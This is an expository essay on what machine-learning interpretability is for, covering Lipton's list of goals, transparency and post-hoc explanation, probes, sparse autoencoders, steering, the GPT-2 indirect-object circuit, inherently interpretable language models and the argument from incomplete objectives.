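# Trust, causality, transferability and informativeness: what interpretability is for, and which of these goals reverse-engineering a model serves

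## The list of goals and the two kinds of interpretability

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what a model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. This is difficult because engineers train models on large sets of examples instead of writing rules for recognising a tumour or answering a question. A modern neural network trained this way consists of millions or billions of numbers, and no one can work out their joint effect just by reading them. Researchers have developed many tools to help, including some that highlight the pixels that mattered to a classification and others that restrict the model to a form simple enough to follow. Mechanistic reverse-engineering is more ambitious. Researchers look for the internal variables and steps by which a trained network computes its outputs, and test them by intervention, which means changing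 an input or an internal value and observing what happens to the output.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature and found that researchers wanted interpretable models for different and sometimes conflicting reasons, applied the word to unrelated properties, and often declared a model interpretable without argument. He listed the goals that interpretability might serve, which the literature calls desiderata, and divided interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns whatever else one can learn from a model after training. An early version of the paper has four goals and three forms of post-hoc explanation. In revision he added fair and ethical decisions to the goals and gave local explanations their own heading. A journal version followed in 2018.

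### What test scores leave out

The paper covers only supervised learning, in which an algorithm receives many pairs of an input and its correct output, such as a CT scan and a diagnosis, and produces a model that predicts the output for new inputs. Lipton chose this scope to examine a common claim about supervised learning, that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He set aside reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions. He thought such systems might meet some of the goals by interacting with their surroundings, but they would have to experiment in the real world to do so, and they too need a single number to maximise.

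Engineers score a supervised model using only its predictions on examples held back from training and the correct answers. If this score captured everything people cared about, they would have no reason to ask for an interpretation as well. Lipton takes their asking as a sign that they have objectives the score misses.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* traces the mismatch to two sources. Some objectives are hard to write as a mathematical function. For example, a hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and the law at once, and no formula measures ethics (later authors call this kind of gap incompleteness). In other cases, the model operates in a world that differs from its training data. The paper's 2018 journal version gives the example of a data set in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier can learn to call every orange thing a basketball and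 still score well on held-out images, because those come from the same collection.

### The five goals

**Trust.** Many authors offer interpretability as a means to trust without defining trust. If they mean confidence that the model will predict accurately, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy, and interpretability adds nothing. They may instead mean ease of mind, since a person can feel more comfortable with a model they understand even if the understanding serves no other purpose. Or they may mean confidence that the model will serve people's real objectives in the conditions where they will use it. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime to help a police department decide where to send officers. One may trust its forecasts and still doubt that it accounts for racial bias in the training data, or for its own contribution to over-policing some neighbourhoods.

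The journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* also discusses trust as willingness to hand over control. Trust in this sense depends on which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. If the model errs only where people also err, handing over the decision is not expected to make results worse, but human supervision is still useful if the model fails on cases that people get right. Comparing the model's errors with people's requires labelled cases but doesn't require looking inside the model, so ordinary testing can largely establish whether to trust a model in this sense.

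**Causality.** Supervised learning finds associations, and researchers hope to learn about the world from them. For example, a simple regression might reveal a strong association between thalidomide use and birth defects. An unobserved factor could in principle cause both, so Lipton claims only that interpretation can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by experiment. Causality here refers to causes in the world the data describe, not to causes inside the model.

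**Transferability.** Engineers usually split one data set at random into a training part and a test part, so a good test score shows that a model works on inputs like those it was trained on, called in-distribution inputs. People often need it to work on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs too, which differ systematically from the training data. Credit scoring is Lipton's example. The American firm FICO trains its models by logistic regression, a linear method, and cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. Borrowers can manipulate several of the inputs. Someone who gets a higher credit limit and spends as before improves their debt ratio without becoming better able to repay, and if enough people do this, the score may stop predicting repayment. FICO itself publishes advice on raising one's score, which suggests that an interpretable model can also be easy to game. Deployment can also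 make a model's predictions wrong without any gaming. A well-known pneumonia model rated asthma patients low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, so using its ratings to reduce their care could raise their risk.

**Informativeness.** Models often advise people rather than make decisions themselves. Such a model is trained to reduce error, but its purpose is to provide useful information, and an interpretation can add to the information in the prediction. For example, a diagnostic model might show a doctor similar past cases. Lipton stresses that this can help even if it reveals nothing about how the model works internally.

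**Fair and ethical decisions.** Courts consult predictions of reoffending when they decide whom to release or detain. Engineers evaluate such models by accuracy or by AUC-ROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Neither metric gives much assurance that the predictions do not discriminate by race, so people who want fair decisions ask for interpretable models. Reasons may also help a person refused a loan challenge the decision if it rests on a false premise. Lipton complained that published research hardly touched on contesting decisions.

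### Transparency at three levels

Transparency is, informally, the opposite of being a black box. Lipton applies the term to the whole model, its parts and the algorithm that trains it.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can contemplate all of it at once, meaning that they can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Most people could do this for a linear model with 20 parameters, but few would claim to for one with a thousand. "Reasonable" is vague, but human capacity is so limited that the vagueness spans only a few orders of magnitude. A model's size can also overstate the work needed to follow a prediction, since a decision tree may have a huge number of nodes while each prediction follows a single path from the root to a leaf. No family of models is simulatable in every case, and a deep tree or an unwieldy list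 of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

*Decomposability* asks that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might stand for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure exceeds 150, and a weight in a linear model might stand for the strength of an association. The inputs must make sense too, which excludes models that use anonymous or heavily engineered variables. Lipton warns against accepting such readings blindly, because a weight can look intelligible on its own and still depend on which other inputs the model has. For example, the weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency.

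*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on data not yet collected. This gives some reassurance to anyone running a system that retrains automatically. Deep learning's optimisation methods are powerful in practice, but they come with no such proof, and nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

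*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2019), a survey that adopts the scheme, treats the levels as nested, so every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from the 2016 definitions. A neural network with ten weights is easy to work through on paper, but no theorem guarantees that retraining it would produce the same weights. The nesting becomes plausible only because the survey redefines algorithmic transparency as a user's understanding of how the model gets from input to output, which is close to what the other two levels already describe.

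### Post-hoc explanation

People are not transparent at any of these levels, but they still explain their decisions. Their explanations are useful even though the process of explaining may well be distinct from the process of deciding. Similarly, a post-hoc explanation gives information extracted from a trained model without necessarily showing how the model works. This is attractive in practice because an engineer can keep the most accurate model available and explain it afterwards. Lipton distinguishes four forms of post-hoc explanation.

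- *Text.* One model acts and another produces words about it. In a system by Krening and colleagues, a reinforcement learner chooses actions in a game, and a second model turns the learner's internal state into a verbal account of strategy. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its accounts may sound right and still misdescribe the learner.
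- *Visualization.* Researchers plot a network's internal representations on a flat map where similar items lie close together, or alter an image step by step so that it excites chosen nodes more strongly. When Mordvintsev and colleagues did the latter, dog faces spread across the picture, probably because the training images included so many animals.
- *Local explanation.* This describes what the model depends on near a single input. A saliency map takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, in other words how far a small change to that pixel would move the output. A method by Ribeiro and colleagues fits a small linear model that imitates the original in the neighbourhood of one case.
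- *Explanation by example.* The model's internal activations place every case somewhere in a space of learned features, and the nearest neighbours of a new case serve as its explanation: this tumour looks malignant because, to the model, it resembles these others. Doctors cite case studies in much the same way.

Lipton is doubtful about most of this. A saliency map is only local, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. The imitation method of Ribeiro and colleagues also works on models without gradients, but people mostly apply it to models that have them, and its results on images depend on how the user divides the picture into patches. The journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* identifies an underlying problem, which is that researchers discuss the form and appeal of explanations but lack a standard for when one is correct. Some judge explanations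 by asking people which one they prefer.

His best-known warning about that practice is that engineers who tune explanations until people find them satisfying may, deliberately or not, build a system that produces plausible but misleading ones. Institutions already give such explanations. Journalists and social scientists have shown that attributing admissions decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

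Experiments have since confirmed the warning for saliency maps and related methods. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) describes a sanity check in which researchers randomised parts of a model's parameters and found that a few methods still produced the same explanations. Explanations that stay the same after this change can hardly describe what the model had learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some respond to changes in the input that have no effect on the model. These findings concern faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. Readers cannot judge faithfulness from how convincing an explanation sounds.

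### Linear models and deep networks

Lipton uses these distinctions to argue that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks in some senses but not in others. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they are not simulatable when they have thousands of inputs, or decomposable when the inputs are elaborate constructions. The inputs are often elaborate because a linear model may need heavily hand-engineered ones to perform as well as a deep network, which works on raw or lightly processed data whose meaning is plain. In Lipton's own clinical research, linear models came close to recurrent neural networks only with such hand-engineered inputs. Deep networks also suit some post-hoc explanation better, because they learn rich representations that people can visualize, describe in words or cluster. Linear models have the better record in studying the natural world, though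 Lipton knows of no theoretical reason why they must.

The argument slightly overstates how decomposable deep networks are. His definition of decomposability covers parameters and calculations as well as inputs, and a network that reads ordinary pixels still has millions of weights with no intuitive meaning. He is right, however, that being linear does not by itself make a model simulatable or decomposable.

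Lipton advises researchers to settle on a definition of interpretability before calling anything interpretable. Someone who claims transparency can demonstrate it directly, while someone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state the objective it serves and give evidence that it does so. He also warns that simple, transparent models may win doctors' trust in the short run but hold back better medical care in the long run, and that preferring them can be a concession to institutional bias against new methods.

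### Longer lists

Later surveys extended the list. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 contributions and identified nine goals, adding confidence (stable and reliable operation), accessibility for non-experts, interactivity and privacy awareness. They assign each goal an audience. Fairness, for example, concerns regulators and the people affected by decisions, while informativeness concerns everyone. They also record which publications state each goal, and informativeness is the most common by a wide margin, followed by transferability. They list nine publications for trustworthiness, which several authors call the primary aim of explainable AI, seven for causality and one for privacy. They also add two post-hoc forms of interpretability. Simplification rebuilds the whole model as a less complex one, and feature relevance scores each input variable for its influence on the output.

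As such lists grew, it became unclear what each item was a property of. Li and colleagues sort an even longer list by this criterion. Informativeness and plausibility depend on whether a person can understand the explanation. Faithfulness is a property of the algorithm that generates the explanation. Fairness, transferability and privacy are standards for the model, and accountability applies to the system as a whole. These distinctions matter in practice because a perfectly faithful explanation can describe an unfair model. The use of the word "trust" has also shifted. In the 2016 list, trust is something a person places in the model, whereas Li and colleagues count it among the properties of explanation algorithms.

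*Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review from 2025, found no consensus among surveys on the right desiderata. It also reports that some of the usual entries, including fairness and trustworthiness, are goals that people pursue through explanation rather than qualities of an explanation. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) instead sets three basic requirements. The system must capture true relationships in the data, the interpretation must faithfully reflect the system's internal decision-making, and the information must be useful to a particular group of people for a particular task. This scheme needs no fixed list of goals because the task determines the goal.

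### Grades of access

Methods also differ in how much of the model the investigator must be able to reach. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, borrow their terms from software testing. Black-box access lets a person choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access opens everything, including the weights (the parameters fixed by training), the activations (the values that the network's units take while it processes an input), the gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between. In order of increasing reach, the main grades and some of the techniques that they permit are these:

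| The investigator can reach | Techniques that become possible |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Test sets, attacks written by hand, questions to the model about itself, local imitation models |
| Output probabilities | Attacks that follow small shifts in how likely the model makes each output |
| Gradients | Saliency maps, attacks that calculate the most damaging change to an input |
| Activations and weights | Explanation by nearest neighbours, probes, sparse autoencoders, steering, circuits |

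Casper and colleagues name two further kinds of access. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any process on a model but not copy its parameters. "Outside-the-box" access supplies context such as training data, source code and the developer's internal test results.

Papers differ in how they use terms for levels of access to a model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, treats access to log-probabilities and access to weights as separate grades and calls black-box access the weakest form of access to a trained model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" to mean access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not to the model's internals. The distinction between black-box and white-box methods is easier to keep consistent. A black-box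 method uses only inputs and outputs, including a model's statements about itself, while a white-box method uses activations, gradients or weights, whether or not it explains the mechanism.

The access a method needs to a model is separate from whether the method offers transparency or post-hoc explanation. A local imitation model needs only the original model's outputs, a saliency map needs gradients, and explanation by example usually needs activations, yet all three are post-hoc. White-box access also doesn't guarantee transparency, because a developer who has every weight of a large network can still be unable to simulate it or give its parts an intuitive meaning.

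### Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and circuits

Most current research on the inside of models studies transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its results to it. Early researchers hoped to interpret single neurons, but Barez and colleagues report that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore tend to look for *features*, patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept. They usually assume that a feature is a direction in the space of activations, an assumption that works in many cases but not all.

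A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To test whether a layer carries information about grammatical gender, they collect its activations for labelled words and measure how well the probe predicts the labels. Success may reflect the probe's capacity to fit patterns, so careful researchers also train it on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

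A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few features out of a large learned dictionary, commonly several times as large as the number of dimensions in h. An encoder turns h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder D rebuilds the original from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

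where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the active features, which drives most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two. People, or other language models, then name each feature by examining the inputs that activate it most. The dictionaries have known defects: features can duplicate or absorb one another, a different random start can yield different features, and a feature with a convincing name may play no causal part in what the model does.

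*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. A common method is to collect two sets of prompts, such as requests that the model refuses and similar requests that it answers, average the activations for each set, and use the difference between the averages, v, as the direction. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α controls the strength. If refusals become more or less frequent as α changes, this is evidence that the direction influences refusal. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the change may disturb several features at once, and a direction that works on one task or model may fail on another.

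A *circuit* is a set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that together carry out some behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by *activation patching*. They run the model on one input, replace a chosen component's activations with those from a run on an altered input, and measure how much the output changes. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. In small attention-only transformers, one component copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the preceding B. A second component, at the latest B, uses that information to locate C and predict it again. A complete account would have to identify a circuit that is necessary for the behaviour, so that removing it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient, so that the behaviour survives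 when researchers disrupt everything else. Barez and colleagues write that, in practice, a circuit is rarely necessary, sufficient and small at the same time, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

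## Where reverse-engineering falls between transparency and post-hoc explanation

Mechanistic reverse-engineering is hard to place in Lipton's division between transparency and post-hoc explanation. Like transparency, it is meant to show how a model works. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) classifies it as post-hoc because researchers apply it after training, usually to networks that weren't designed to be readable. Lipton called his division useful but not absolute, and noted that some post-hoc techniques try to uncover what particular parameters do, an aim he counts as transparency.

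In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A sparse autoencoder fails this causal test because it only approximates the model's activations. Interventions such as activation patching do act on the model's own parts, and Gao, Meng and colleagues consider them more locally faithful. They still classify these interventions as post-hoc, and object that the findings are too fine-grained to combine easily into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

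Much of what reverse-engineering produces is also post-hoc explanation. In one method that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers replace a transformer's MLPs (the layers that process each position in the text separately) with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network trained to imitate them using sparse features. They then trace how these features influence one another on a single prompt, and an automated pipeline describes each feature in words. The result is a labelled diagram of a substitute for the model, and it can mislead as other post-hoc explanations do. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested the method on a toy model whose mechanism was known. The transcoder could rewrite a multi-step chain as a sum of single steps, which matched the toy model's behaviour but misdescribed how it worked.

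### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour, analyses the model's own components. The model is GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head assigns weights to the tokens (words or pieces of words) up to the current position and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to that position.

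The task is to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the indirect object, Mary. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. A simple procedure can do this by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

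To find out whether the model does something similar, the researchers worked backwards from its output using *path patching*. They replaced what one head sends along one route with what it would have sent for a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for Mary over John fell. This identified a few late heads that directly affect the output. They then searched for the heads that influence those, and continued back through the network. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

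| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first and passes on its position |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | Uses that copy to signal, by a second route, that "John" is a repeat |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Carries the signal to the end of the sentence and turns the name movers away from "John" |
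| Name mover | Attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes |
| Backup name mover | Takes over the copying if researchers disable the name movers |

Wang and colleagues checked the circuit by fixing every attention head outside it at its average activation. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the full model's margin between the two names. However, a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads did about as well, so this result cannot show that the account is complete. In a harder test, the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared their behaviour. The two still behaved alike when heads were removed at random or a class at a time. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets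 of heads whose removal opened a gap between the two as large as 87 per cent of the original margin. Heads outside the circuit must therefore contribute something that is missing from the account.

Other parts of the computation remain unexplained. The experiments left the MLPs intact, yet the model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first layer is disabled. Wang and colleagues do not know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the induction heads produce a signal about position, which is not their usual function. Their measure compares only two names, so the circuit does not explain why the model predicts a name at all. The correct name received an average probability of 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test bed, reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent for the model, presumably because it counts any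 other word as a mistake.

The account did suggest where the model might fail. Since the circuit relies on detecting repetition, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. A second mention of Mary is an obvious thing to try, though, and they concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

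### Reverse-engineering at the three levels of transparency

Lipton's definition of *simulatability* requires a person to step through every calculation. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but it has more than a hundred million parameters, too many for anyone to do this for the whole model. The circuit is also far too large, since its 26 attention heads have roughly 200,000 weights each, or about five million in total. Anyone can apply the three-step procedure to a new sentence by hand, but that simulates a description of the circuit rather than the circuit itself.

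Research on features and circuits mainly aims at *decomposability*, since it tries to divide a network into parts that have an intuitive meaning. Researchers have not settled which parts to use. They have largely moved from single neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the autoencoders provide. A part's role can also change with the input, as it does for the induction heads, so an explanation that holds for one task may not hold in general.

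Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested decomposability one weight at a time, on text like the training data. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to describe those places. One weight, for example, mattered when the current token was "import" or "from". To pass, a function had to hold at no more than half of all positions. Restoring the weight only where the function held had to recover at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most a quarter. They then repeated the test on text the language model had not seen.

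In two models trained to have very few nonzero weights, about 15 and 10 per cent of those weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary, dense models. The descriptions are post-hoc, because they are machine-written text about a trained model, but each makes a prediction that an intervention can refute. They cover only part of decomposability, because they state when a weight matters but not what it computes. The true share of interpretable weights may be higher than these figures, since functions of nearby tokens cannot express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person".

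*Algorithmic transparency* corresponds to research on how training forms mechanisms. Barez and colleagues survey work that tracks features as they form, consolidate and drift during training, and that looks for internal signs that a new ability is about to appear. Such work could explain why a mechanism exists. Wang and colleagues suspect, for instance, that backup name movers arise from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so favors redundancy, but they did not test this. This research falls well short of the convergence proofs Lipton had in mind.

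### Rudin's case for transparent models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that when the stakes are high, people should build transparent models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One argument for this is that if a simple explanation matches the opaque model on every input, the model is unnecessary, because people could use the explanation instead. If the explanation does not always match, it is wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it may not know which.

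Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate this with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race beyond race's links with age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues consider this inference faulty, because a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. They also criticise COMPAS. It can require more than 130 inputs, typing errors in those inputs have affected people's sentences, and it seems to be no more accurate than a small decision tree using only a couple of variables.

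The usual defence of opaque models is that they are more accurate. Rudin and colleagues answer that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of past strokes, most algorithms perform about equally well. Many different models may then come close to the lowest possible error, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is interpretable. They propose searching for it directly, by training a model to minimise

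average error + C × interpretability penalty

where the penalty might count the branches of a tree, and C sets how much accuracy one would give up for a simpler model. In practice an interpretable model may even end up more accurate, because its users can find mistakes in the data and correct them. Nor is the aim to make people trust models. A readable model may well give them grounds for distrust, and Rudin and colleagues want people to be able to decide.

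They accept that low-stakes uses such as advertising probably do not need interpretable models, and neither do tasks where a person can check the result afterwards. They also admit that interpretable models can be much harder to build, because the optimisation may be computationally difficult and experts may need several attempts to agree on what "interpretable" should mean for their problem.

The case for using inherently interpretable models is strongest for decisions like bail and weakest for language models. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks do better on raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little. For images, they cite interpretable neural networks that match the accuracy of opaque ones. No known decision tree can hold a conversation or write software, so for language the realistic alternative to reverse-engineering is a large network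 trained under constraints that make it easier to read. The usual reply to Rudin is that such constraints require too much computing power or reduce performance too much.

### Language models built to be readable

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team deleted as much of each model as it could while keeping performance on the task. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from dense models of similar ability.

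One of these circuits selects a single or double quotation mark to end a string. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that marks an opening quotation mark and another that gives its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the output. A person can follow every step, so this circuit is simulatable, unlike the one in GPT-2 small.

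Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute this average, causing the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two, as if it were flat. The model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to reach the most capable models. Interpreting each of three circuits took a researcher about a day, even though they chose tasks that seemed simple. As a partial remedy, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed the dense model's output as expected.

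A small circuit that performs a task well may not be the mechanism the full model uses. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) confirmed that sparse models usually yield smaller circuits, then applied the same kind of deletion to a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, so deletion can create a mechanism as well as reveal one. In a simplified version of the indirect object task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori selected circuits using only pairs of opposite gender. On pairs of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, while many of the circuits gave it almost none. These circuits apparently used a shortcut that works only when the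 genders differ. Drori attributes the problem to the deletion procedure and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

Later designs take less compute to train but make less of the computation readable. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights dense and makes the activations sparse. Before each MLP, the network has to express its activations as a few features from a very large dictionary. It computes each feature's direction from its index number by a fixed rule, so the dictionary need not be stored in memory. The MLP receives only these features, so the model must be using them, whereas a sparse autoencoder added later may find features that the model doesn't use. At 1.3 billion parameters, training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as for a dense model of similar ability. The features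 worked at least as well as those of sparse autoencoders for probing, and better for steering.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a larger model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters and comes from the company Guide Labs. They extracted about 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, used them to label over a trillion tokens of text, and trained the model to route its predictions through a layer of these concepts just before the output. The score of each possible output is therefore an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and an unlabelled remainder, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining. The concept layer accounts for 4 per cent of the parameters. Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as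 much computing power, and in smaller trials the penalty from adding the layer did not grow with scale.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design, because the paper's own language models match equivalent opaque ones. Under its definition, a model is interpretable if it uses concepts as its user does, its output depends only on those concepts, and it combines them in ways simple enough for the user to follow. A model can meet all three conditions without being fully transparent, because the computation that detects the concepts can remain opaque. Steerling-8B has the same limitation. Its concept layer shows which concepts contributed to an output, but the transformer beneath it, which determines when each concept applies, would still have to be reverse-engineered.

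## The view that explanations serve goals nobody can fully write down

Rudin ties the need for transparent models to the stakes of a decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose a different test for when people need an explanation. They begin with systems that need none, such as those that sort post by postal code, choose advertisements, or keep aircraft from colliding. Advertisement systems need no explanation because a bad choice does little harm. An aircraft collision does great harm, but people trust the systems that prevent it, though they are imperfect, because engineers have studied the problem well and tested the systems thoroughly in real use. High stakes alone therefore do not create a need for explanation.

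Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanations to *incompleteness*, a gap between the objective that engineers wrote down and what people want. They distinguish this from uncertainty, as in an estimate of a missile's position that combines several sensors' readings. Engineers can calculate how uncertain that estimate is and allow for it. Incompleteness produces an error of unknown size, because the calculation leaves out a relevant consideration, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the omission.

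An explanation can help here because a person can check reasons without a complete specification. Nobody can list in advance every confounding factor that might make a credit score discriminatory, but someone who sees the reasons behind a score may recognise a bad reason. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make gaps in the specification visible.

They describe five situations in which gaps arise. Scientists want knowledge but cannot fully define it, so they cannot train a model to maximise it. In ethics, fairness may be too abstract to encode, and engineers who protect some groups can still overlook other biases. Researchers found gender stereotypes in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) only after the embeddings had been built. An objective may also stand in for a broader one, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control but ignores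 whether patients will keep to the treatment. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case. Finally, nobody can test a complex system on every input or flag every undesirable output in advance.

The last situation, which they call safety, only partly fits their definition of incompleteness. "Do not drive off the road" is a complete objective, but nobody can test a system on every road. More testing reduces that difficulty, though it may never remove it. Safety fits the definition only where people cannot say beforehand which outputs are undesirable.

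### Two models with the same score

In an invented example, a lender trains two models to predict who will repay a loan and tests both on 1,000 past applicants. Both models use income and debts. Model A also uses payment history, while Model B uses how formally the applicant writes, which predicts repayment about as well in the lender's records. Each model correctly predicts the outcome for 900 of the applicants. The lender compares the models only on accuracy, because it has not occurred to anyone that a model might use how formally an applicant writes.

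The lender is uncertain about the models' true accuracy but can reduce that uncertainty by testing more cases. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points either way with 1,000 test cases and about 0.2 with 100,000. More cases would not break the models' tie at 90 per cent, though, and the objection to Model B has nothing to do with accuracy.

An explanation that listed tone among Model B's reasons would let a loan officer object that the model penalises people who left school early or who write in a second language. The lender could then turn the objection into a rule, such as a limit on how much the approval rate may change when someone rewrites the same applications in a different tone. A tester could enforce that rule using outputs alone. The explanation is useful only for drawing attention to the problem, and someone could notice the problem without it, because the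 models can disagree about at most 200 of the 1,000 applicants and a patient reader of those cases might notice the informal letters.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers mostly judge interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They propose three kinds of evaluation, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble real use.

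*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. Doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanations, and researchers measure whether the explanations help them catch more errors, learn new facts or discriminate less. An important baseline is how much explanations from other people help. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change to get a different output. *Functionally grounded* evaluation measures a formal proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree, without human participants. The OpenAI team used one such proxy, circuit size, to compare sparse and dense transformers.

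Proxies take little effort to measure, but Doshi-Velez and Kim accept them mainly where experiments with people have already shown that the proxy tracks something useful. In the lender's case, an explanation of Model B that left out tone would do well on a proxy that rewards brevity, but it would be useless to the loan officer. To connect the three kinds of evaluation, they imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and each method's measured success in the cells. Researchers could then look for what successful pairings have in common, such as whether users need the reasons for one decision or a model's general pattern, how much time they have, and how expert they are. The table would be expensive to complete because each cell would require an experiment in a real application.

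### Writing a better objective instead

The obvious remedy for an incomplete objective is to specify what is missing. Lipton recommends this for some problems, through richer loss functions and performance metrics. One of his examples is cost-sensitive learning, which penalises some mistakes more heavily than others. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves observe that research on fairness and privacy flourished without interpretability once researchers had formal definitions.

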